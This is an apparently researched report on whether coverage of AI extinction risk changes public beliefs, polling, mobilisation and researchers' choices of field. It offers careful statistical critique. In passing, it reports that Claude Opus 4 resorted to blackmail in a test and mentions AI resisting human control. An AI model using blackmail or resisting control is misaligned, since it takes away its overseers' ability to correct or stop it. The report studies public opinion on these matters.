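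That makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its range. If five people's answers count as 12.5, 30, 50, 70 and 87.5 per cent, and the middle person moves up one range, the median jumps from 50 to 70 but the average rises by only four points. At Harvard the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer.

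The change was larger among people who knew less about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if the argument itself had persuaded people, since those who already knew it would learn less. But the drop among experts amounts to two people, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just heard a lot that was new to her might decide that she had known only "a little" before.

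The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of Soares's argument from the effect of spending an hour in a room full of worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. They also had an interest in the result, since one of them was the speaker.

The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and 93 per cent of the 89 agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the average change would look larger than it was.

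A higher estimate of the risk also does not show that the audience was better informed. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz compares two sets of expert forecasts. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, while another put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, which Véliz takes as a sign that nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is.

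### Persuading people and mobilising them

The Harvard survey measured what people believed, not whether they acted on it. A campaigner who wants a law needs people to write to their representatives, join a group or change their vote. In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, says the concern "kind of dissipates" among listeners who say they are on his side, walk away thinking about what a crazy world it is, and do nothing more.

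A nurse who reads a long article on AI might raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 5 to 20 per cent. Before she writes to her representative, she must also decide that writing matters more than anything else she could do that evening, believe that a letter might help, and know what to ask for. The article may have given her only the estimate. The extinction statement of May 2023, for example, named no law for readers to ask for.

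In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would lead to action. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

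This method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, because many would call all of them important if asked to rate each one separately. Over 15 questions, each person saw a typical message three or four times alongside different alternatives, so the researchers could work out the messages' relative strength.

Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, messages about children did nearly as well, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

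A message about extinction could rank last and still persuade people to act. Suppose it would lead 10 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about jobs would lead 12. Nearly everybody might still pick the jobs message as the stronger one, which would put extinction far behind in the ranking. The survey could also have produced the same ranking if both messages would persuade almost nobody to act. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to predict their own behaviour and did not observe whether they signed petitions or wrote letters.

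Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one odd message about an AI therapist, and better wording might have raised the average for existential risk too.

The researchers are not neutral. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on the risks of AI, and the paper is written openly as a guide for campaigners. Their interest does not obviously favour the result, though, because they believe that the risk of extinction is real and would presumably have been pleased to learn that people respond to it. Their recommendation to campaign on jobs and children deserves more suspicion, since they use the survey to justify it.

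Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction does not mobilise people:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic.
- They respond better to things they can connect with their own lives.

The researchers say they have not tested any of these explanations on messages about AI. Avoiding thoughts of death can't be the whole answer, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. The lack of a personal connection fits the results more closely, since a parent can picture her son becoming attached to a chatbot but has no experience of a machine taking over the world.

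Even concern about jobs may be hard to turn into political action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about their work but rarely connected the threat to it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore outperform others in a test without moving people to act politically.

An average can also hide the few people who matter most to a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community, whom they treat as unusual. But a warning that bores 990 readers in 1,000 and persuades the other ten to spend their evenings campaigning may achieve more than a message that everybody mildly likes, even though it would come last in a survey of this kind.

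Their strategy relies on nearly the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. They hope public anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that the effort could produce only something narrower, such as an age limit for chatbots. An age limit would protect some children but would not stop an AI from resisting human control.

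### How long the effects last

None of these studies followed up with participants later. Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered in the same survey in which they read the headlines, as did Obozintsev's, and the Harvard audience answered at the end of the evening. The effects on belief may last for years, but these studies measured them only within minutes of exposure, or about an hour at most.

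The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published in March 2026, describes how public talk of extinction died down after the 2023 warnings, as people moved on and began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Search data do not clearly confirm this, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" grew between 2021 and 2025, though unevenly and from a very low base. Even if people did stop talking about extinction, they may still have believed in the danger. That belief could have made them quicker to take a new warning seriously, which might partly explain why Coxon's resignation attracted so much interest six months after the piece was published.

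To test this, researchers could question the same people again after a week and after three months, and compare them with a group that had read about something else. They would also have to vary how often people saw a warning. Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw five headlines once, while anyone who followed the news in September 2026 could have seen five a day for weeks. With that much repetition, people might remember the idea better, or they might start ignoring the warnings.

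## Opinion polls before and after waves of coverage

In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. The share fell to 36 per cent by the end of 2024, then rose to 43 per cent by the summer of 2025. Polls from September 2026 produced figures as high as 73 per cent, but those pollsters asked different questions, and a similar question had produced equally high figures in 2023.

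Polls that repeat a question in the same words can show whether opinion changed when coverage did, but not what caused the change. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that such comparable data are rare for AI because most surveys cover only one point in time.

### Fear of extinction in America since 2023

The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more.

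| Date of poll | Coverage around that time | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | Days after the open letter and Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | Nearly six months after the extinction statement | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | No comparable wave | 36% |
| March 2025 | Shortly before *AI 2027* | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | Nearly three months after *AI 2027* | 43% |

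The drop in concern between 2023 and 2024 would fit a story in which the warnings of spring 2023 worried people and the worry then wore off. But the April poll took place five days after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, so the series has no poll from before the wave. Americans may have been just as concerned in February, when ChatGPT was already famous. The series also doesn't show how the extinction statement affected concern, which may have jumped in June 2023 and fallen again by November, or may not have changed at all.

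The rise in 2025 overlaps with the publication of *AI 2027* in April and with reports in May that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. However, other worries grew by nearly as much. Between March and June, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and the shares very concerned about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points. The share who expected AI to affect society badly had climbed from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent. If stories about extinction had driven the change, concern about extinction should have risen much more than the other worries. It did not, so Americans seem to have become more negative about AI in general.

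However, the share of workers concerned that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours was 35 per cent in both July 2023 and June 2025.

People with more experience of AI tend to be more worried about extinction. In another poll from April 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. This fits poorly with the idea that the press mainly frightens people who have never tried AI. But heavy users probably also read more about AI, so they may have got the idea from articles.

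### How large a change has to be

Each poll questions a sample, so two polls can differ by chance when opinion has not changed. Suppose that 36 per cent of 1,277 people are concerned about extinction in one poll, and 39 per cent of a different 1,277 people are concerned in the next. A newspaper might report that concern is growing. The margin of error for the difference, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

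1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or about 3.8 percentage points. The three-point rise is smaller than that. If opinion had not changed at all, chance would still produce a gap of three points or more about 12 per cent of the time.

The margin of error for a difference between two polls is larger than the margin pollsters report for a single poll, because both polls contribute error. For two polls of the same size, it is about 1.4 times as large. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which increases the error further.

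By this test, the fall from 46 to 36 per cent in YouGov's series is real, because it is several times larger than sampling error could explain. The fall from 46 to 43 per cent during 2023 is close to the limit of what sampling error could explain. YouGov gives a margin of about 4 points for its June 2025 poll. If the March poll was of similar size, the margin for the change between the two is nearly 6 points, which the rise from 37 to 43 per cent only just exceeds. December's 36 per cent makes the rise more believable, since two low results in a row are less likely to be due to chance than one.

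### Britain before and after ChatGPT

YouGov (2023) describes a survey in which Britons choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, well before the 2023 wave of coverage, 5 per cent chose robots or AI. The share was 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent about fifteen months later, around the time of the extinction statement. No other cause on the list gained between the last two surveys.

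This is the best sign in any of the polls that something in 2022 and 2023 changed what people thought about AI and extinction. It does not show that press coverage caused the change, because ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys.

Even after the rise, AI was far behind nuclear war, which 55 per cent chose, and also behind climate change and pandemics. Britons were also no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, with about one in ten expecting one.

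The share who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose much further, from 44 to 64 per cent in a year. But it had already risen by 17 points between 2016 and 2022, when few people named AI as a likely cause of extinction and warnings about it were much less prominent. People can support precautions against something they think is unlikely, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

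The effect on beliefs about extinction does not seem to have kept growing. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers a later survey that offered a similar list in several countries. Between 9 and 16 per cent of people in each country chose AI, so no country's share was higher than Britain's in 2023. In September 2026 YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but "impact" includes jobs and fraud as well as extinction.

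### The polls of September 2026

Three national polls followed within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay. The research firm Public First ran the earliest for the news site *Politico*, questioning 2,064 Americans online from 13 to 15 September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes *Politico*'s summary that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day".

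That number depends on which answers *Politico* counted. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a report by the Russian news agency Interfax, adds that 15 per cent saw a very small risk, 7 per cent saw none and 15 per cent could not answer. People who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, so *Politico* could have included them and reported 78 per cent. It could also have been more cautious and reported only the 37 per cent who saw at least a significant risk.

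The 17 per cent figure is hard to take literally, because it would mean that more than one American in six is roughly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger. Some respondents probably chose the top answer to express strong dislike of AI, or because they were clicking through quickly.

CBS News then surveyed Americans from 16 to 18 September. Its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, but even more worry about people using the models to do harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, similarly reports that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten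 human survival, the highest figure of the month. Some of them may have been thinking of terrorists using a chatbot, which is a different danger from the one Coxon and Hubinger described.

None of this shows that September's coverage raised concern. To show that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after the coverage. The Quinnipiac University Poll did this with another question, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans thought it would, and in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, the resignation and the essay, 53 per cent did. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was about as precise, the margin for the difference is nearly 5 points, so the two-point fall could be due to chance.

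One explanation is that the coverage had little effect. Another is that the question asked about people's daily lives, which a machine that might kill everyone in ten years does not affect today. The share expecting more harm than good had already risen by 11 points, from 44 per cent in April 2025, during a year of relatively modest extinction coverage. It then held steady through the heaviest coverage so far.

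Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. YouGov's series on extinction shows a similar fall and rise over a shorter period, although the two firms asked about different things. Both could reflect a general mood about AI, which may depend as much on novelty, prices, politics and experience at work as on the news.

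Expectations about jobs had also worsened before September. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

### How 27, 53 and 73 per cent can all be right

Reputable polls from the summer and autumn of 2026 could support a claim that 27, 53 or 73 per cent of Americans held a gloomy view of AI. In a poll for the American magazine *The Argument*, 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The 53 and 73 per cent figures are the Quinnipiac results on harm in daily life and on human survival.

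A respondent can consistently belong to some of these groups and not others. For example, a teacher whose pupils hand in essays written by chatbots might say that AI does more harm than good in her life, which puts her in the 53 per cent. If she puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, she would call it unlikely and so fall outside the 27 per cent, but she might still find that chance alarming and belong to the 73 per cent who are concerned about human survival. An engineer who relies on AI all day and thinks it will probably wipe out humanity in the next century would belong to the 27 and the 73 per cent but not the 53.

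The questions about extinction alone also produce very different figures.

| Poll | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
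| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

Respondents can easily accept the wording "could potentially threaten", since a threat need not come true. "Concerned" is ambiguous, because some people answer according to how likely they think the event is and others according to how terrible it would be. Respondents also use "likely" loosely. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 44 per cent of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 per cent said the same of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion.

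Survey method also affects the results. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and only about 2 per cent gave no answer to the question on human survival, whereas YouGov's respondents answer online, and 13 per cent took neither side in April 2023. Excluding that 13 per cent would raise YouGov's 46 per cent to about 53, so the undecided explain only a small part of the gap.

The wording probably explains most of the rest, because figures above 70 per cent are not new. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey of registered voters, says that in August 2023, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The 73 per cent from September 2026 is 30 points above YouGov's 43 per cent from June 2025 but close to the August 2023 figures, so the apparent trend depends on which earlier poll is used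 for comparison.

British polls differ just as much. YouGov found that 75 per cent of 1,287 adults surveyed were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. When Britons had to choose three likely causes of extinction, at most 17 per cent chose AI. Choosing AI from a list that includes nuclear war and climate change is a harder test of concern than answering a question about AI alone.

Small changes in the options also affect what people seem to want done about AI. *Politico* offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, and 48 per cent chose a pause while 31 per cent wanted to continue. The Quinnipiac poll had four options, including slowing down, which 47 per cent chose. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

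### How left and right moved apart

In 2023, worry about AI causing human extinction was almost unrelated to politics, but liberals now worry more than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of the population and nobody else changed their mind, this would raise concern among all Americans by about five points.

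The gap between Democrats and Republicans had opened before Donald Trump claimed in September 2026 that the warnings were a hoax. In March, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI. That same month, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that technology of any kind, not only AI, might end the human race.

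Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans in most of the autumn's polls. In YouGov's survey of 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. In the October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *Politico* found a smaller difference, with about 70 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans seeing a risk, perhaps because it included people who saw only a moderate one.

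These results are hard to explain if more coverage of a risk simply makes readers more worried about it. Up to October 2024, right-wing American outlets mentioned existential risk in a larger share of their articles on AI's harms than left-wing outlets did, yet it was liberals who became more worried. Perhaps the tone of the mentions mattered more than their number, or perhaps people were following politicians. Liberals may also have come to distrust technology companies as the heads of those companies drew closer to Trump, which could explain their worry even if the press persuaded no one that AI is dangerous.

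### What people searched for

Search engines record what people look up without a pollster prompting them. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low in 2023 through the open letter, the extinction statement and Britain's safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with stories about suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager.

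Trippenbach and colleagues see this as support for their view that people respond to dangers close to their own lives. The timing is suggestive, but it is only one rise, and other news about AI laws could have contributed to it. The search phrases are also narrow. Someone shaken by Hinton's warnings might have searched for "Hinton" or "will AI kill us" instead, or learned enough from the article not to search at all.

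Views of Wikipedia's page on existential risk jumped in September 2026, which suggests that people sometimes seek out the subject. A visit to the page shows curiosity, though not necessarily fear.

### Believing in the danger and ranking it

*The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI.

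Only about 2 per cent of voters both thought AI would probably end humanity and ranked it among their top two issues. That was roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else who ranked AI that high. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue.

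The title is unfair to voters, who may have no idea what a politician could do about superintelligence, or may expect extinction to be two hundred years away. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. He compares this to abortion. Polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

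The comparison is limited because an extinction would leave no one to change their vote. A smaller disaster might change votes, and so might an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened the month after the poll.

AI ranked low in other countries too. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, respondents rated the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When Britons said in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 17 per cent thought of an apocalypse and 52 per cent thought of everyday matters such as work. The British result counts against agenda-setting, since it came in the middle of the warnings.

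The September polls measured how concerned people were about AI but not how they ranked it against other issues, so they do not show whether it has since become a voting issue. *Politico* nevertheless presented its results as signs of a "tech-skeptical realignment" of American politics. The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will be the first national test, if exit pollsters include AI among the issues voters can choose.

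## Whether press coverage changes what researchers work on

In medicine, a newspaper story about a research paper probably makes other scientists cite it more. The evidence that coverage of existential risk has drawn AI researchers into safety work is much weaker. The first large grants for AI safety, in 2015, resulted at least as much from private contacts as from press coverage. Researchers' typical estimate of the risk was the same in late 2023 as in 2022, despite the warnings in spring 2023.

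### The strike at the New York Times

Medical papers that the *New York Times* covers receive more citations than papers it doesn't cover. The coverage may attract citations, or the newspaper's reporters may be good at spotting important papers. The sociologist David Phillips and his colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in a 1991 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used a strike that kept the newspaper off sale from August to November 1978, according to a press release from his university, UCSD (1991).

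During the strike, the *Times* still produced a reduced edition for the record, so its journalists kept choosing which medical papers to cover, but the public never saw the stories.

Phillips first looked at papers from 1979, after the strike. He compared papers the *Times* had covered with papers it had not covered from the same category and the same issue of the journal. The covered papers received 73 per cent more citations in the first year after publication, and significantly more in each of the ten years he studied. He then made the same comparison for the strike period.

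Phillips found no citation advantage for the papers reporters picked during the strike, when nobody read their stories, and concluded that publicity itself had raised citations. Suppose a typical uncovered paper gets 20 citations in its first year and a covered one about 35. If the difference is due to reporters' good judgement, the papers they picked during the strike should also get about 35, but if it is due to publicity, those papers should get about 20.

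The 73 per cent figure is easy to misread. *Any publicity is better than none* (Fanelli, 2012) describes it as the gap between papers the *Times* covered and papers it picked during the strike. According to UCSD, it is the gap between papers the *Times* covered in 1979 and papers it did not, and the strike comparison is meant to show what caused that gap.

The comparison rests on few papers because the strike lasted only three months and the study covered a single weekly journal. *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a review of research on publishing, calls the study small and the evidence for a citation advantage tentative. A study this small could have missed a modest advantage during the strike. The journalists may also have taken less care in choosing papers to cover for an edition that would not be sold.

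Later researchers have had no such strike to study. *How do the media report cancer research?*, a study of the BBC's website, notes that this makes it harder to estimate how many citations a paper would have received without press coverage. Anderson, Odom and colleagues (2020), in *A case study exploring associations between popular media attention of scientific research*, analysed about 800 papers and controlled for the reputation of the scientists and the journal. That removes some other explanations, but reporters can still recognise good papers by unknown scientists, and those papers might have been cited more even without coverage.

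### British and Italian newspapers

Fanelli tested the effect of publicity another way, by comparing coverage in British and Italian newspapers. Scientists around the world read English, but few outside Italy read Italian. If newspapers merely pick out good studies, those covered in either language should have a similar citation advantage. If publicity matters, British coverage should increase citations more, and Italian coverage should mainly increase citations from Italians.

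He tested this on papers from 2008 and 2009 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, an American journal that covers many fields. He compared papers that five British and three Italian newspapers had reported with a random sample that none of the eight had mentioned.

| Newspapers that reported the paper | Average citations by April 2012 |
|---|---|
| None of the eight | 20.2 |
| Italian only | 23.4 |
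| British only | 38.0 |
| Both | 35.4 |

Fanelli reports a citation advantage of about 63 per cent for British coverage and 16 per cent for Italian coverage, though the Italian advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The British figure should probably be 88 per cent. His statistical model normally works with logarithms, so its coefficient of 0.63 would mean that British coverage multiplied citations by *e*^0.63, or about 1.88. The averages in the table give the same ratio (38.0 to 20.2). The Italian figure hardly changes under this correction because its coefficient is small.

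The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.22 means that the true increase could be anywhere from about 20 to 190 per cent. The argument depends on the difference between the two countries, which is only borderline statistically significant by the usual test.

Papers covered by Italian newspapers received a larger share of their citations from Italian scientists. Fanelli thinks only local publicity is likely to explain this, because a paper's quality should appeal equally to scientists everywhere. But he also found that Italian newspapers favour research by people working in Italy, and his model of Italian citations does not adjust for where a paper's authors work. Italian scientists may have cited these papers because they knew the authors.

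Together, the two studies make it likely that publicity affects citations, although neither measures the size of the effect well. Changing topics is a much bigger step than citing a paper. A cardiologist can cite a paper she saw in the newspaper by adding one line to her own, but an AI researcher who moves into safety may give up years of expertise, and perhaps a grant. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues looked at topics, but they could not determine whether publicity caused the growth they found.

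### The first large grants for AI safety

Between May 2014 and July 2015, AI safety grew from a concern of a few small institutes into a subject with open grant competitions. The press widely reported Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings for much of that time. This coverage may have contributed to the growth, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Some of that coverage came from the people who later organised the grants. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the May 2014 *Independent* article with Hawking and others, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which opened that spring. The article listed it among the four institutes already working on the problem. Another founder, Jaan Tallinn, was an engineer who had helped build Skype and already gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. The network therefore existed before the article, and its members used the press to reach other people.

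Musk's concern also seems to be older than the article. He had invested in the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, and in June he said he had done so to keep an eye on AI. When he warned about AI on Twitter that August, he recommended Nick Bostrom's book, which is a public source but not press coverage. His remark about the book became news because he was already famous.

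In January 2015 the institute held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, Musk, Bostrom and others. People attended because the organisers invited them, but press coverage may have made some researchers more willing to come, since a subject that Hawking had raised was harder to dismiss as eccentric. It may equally have put some off, because they disliked seeing their work next to pictures of killer robots.

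Days later the institute published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An accompanying document listed familiar computer science topics, such as proving that a program meets its specification, as well as questions of law and economics. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Stuart Russell and Eric Horvitz. Horvitz had organised the Asilomar meeting five years before Hawking's article, so he did not need press coverage to interest him in the subject. The coverage of the letter was a by-product of the Puerto Rico meeting, though it may have attracted signatures from people who had not been there.

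On 15 January Musk promised the institute 10 million dollars for research. Nearly 300 teams applied in the first round, asking for about 100 million in total. In July the institute announced grants for 37 of them, or about one in eight. The grants were worth about 7 million, of which Open Philanthropy supplied more than 1 million.

The applications show that many researchers were willing to do this work if someone paid for it, but they are weaker evidence that anyone had changed their mind. Scientists often describe work they already want to do in terms that suit a new fund, and a specialist in software verification could apply without believing that AI might end humanity. Some of the money also went to people who had worked on the problem for years, including Bostrom and Russell.

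Press coverage most plausibly mattered at this last stage, by spreading news of the competition and making the subject respectable enough for a university department. This could have been tested easily by asking the applicants how they heard of the competition and what they would have worked on otherwise. Without those answers, the simplest account is that a private network persuaded a rich man, and his money attracted the researchers. Press coverage probably helped, but the events can be explained without it.

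### How people say they entered the field

Asking people how they came to AI safety gives results that depend heavily on the question, though it seems the most direct test of the influence of the press. Suppose a doctoral student reads a newspaper article about Hawking and mentions it to a friend, who lends her Bostrom's book. The book leads her to an online forum, where she sees an advertisement for a fellowship and applies. She will name the newspaper if asked where she first heard of the subject, the book if asked what persuaded her, and perhaps the friend or the forum if asked what got her into the field.

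Survey results also depend on how researchers find respondents. A survey advertised on a forum reaches people who use the forum, so it makes forums look important. A survey of people in the field also misses those who read an article but didn't enter the field, so it can't show how often articles recruit readers.

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers about the risks of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material, written for them by others in their field, to philosophical material. Newspaper articles are usually neither technical nor written for researchers. If these stated preferences are a good guide, press coverage might alert researchers to the subject, but a technical paper or a colleague would be more likely to persuade them.

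In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research began publishing interviews with current and former staff of the leading AI companies. The interviews deal more with why people stay than with how they came to work there. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Palisade concedes that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, members of safety teams are over-represented, and people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

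### What AI researchers think the risk is

Coverage can draw researchers into safety work through worry only if it makes them more worried. The longest-running evidence on how worried they are comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that received one of the smaller grants in 2015. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all the questions in that round also appeared in the two earlier ones, so the answers are easier to compare than those in most opinion polls.

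One question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| When AI Impacts asked | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | Year by which such machines are as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction) | 2061 |
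| Summer 2022 | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2024 figures come from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), because AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026.

Between the second and third rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the press reported the warnings of spring 2023. Researchers brought their forecast of machines that can do everything forward by 12 years, but their median estimate of the danger stayed at 5 per cent. If the warnings had frightened them, that estimate should have risen. The earlier date is easier to explain by ChatGPT, which any researcher could try, than by the press coverage.

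The median then doubled by December 2024, although there was no comparable wave of coverage in that period. The warnings may have influenced researchers gradually, as they read the arguments behind the headlines or heard respected colleagues repeat them. New models may also have worried researchers directly. The timing slightly favours the effect of new models, but two intervals are too few to be sure.

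The doubling of the median also makes the change look larger than it was, because a median can jump when only a few people change their answers, as it did at Harvard. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance. If that share had been a couple of points lower, the median of the combined answers would have been below 10 per cent. The average for the main question rose much less than the median, from the 16.2 per cent that Kestin and Soares cite for 2023 to 18.3 per cent.

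Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations in 2024 got a reply, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. Suppose that 35 per cent of all the invited researchers would put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and that 15 per cent of this group replied, compared with 7.5 per cent of the others. The overall response rate would still be about 10 per cent, but 52 per cent of the replies would come from the more worried group, almost exactly what AI Impacts found. There is no evidence that this happened, and the bias could run the other way. Such a bias would distort the trend only if it changed between rounds.

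The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The surveys may therefore miss changes of opinion among the people who work most closely with the most capable systems.

### How the surveys become news

Researchers can also influence the press, which reports what they say about the risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace notes that the group's first survey of researchers was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the third survey, published in January 2024 with answers from 2,778 researchers.

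Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed the survey as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines left out the second half of the question, which covered a permanent loss of human power that need not kill anyone. They also presented a median as an agreed view, although individual researchers may give estimates as far apart as zero and 50 per cent.

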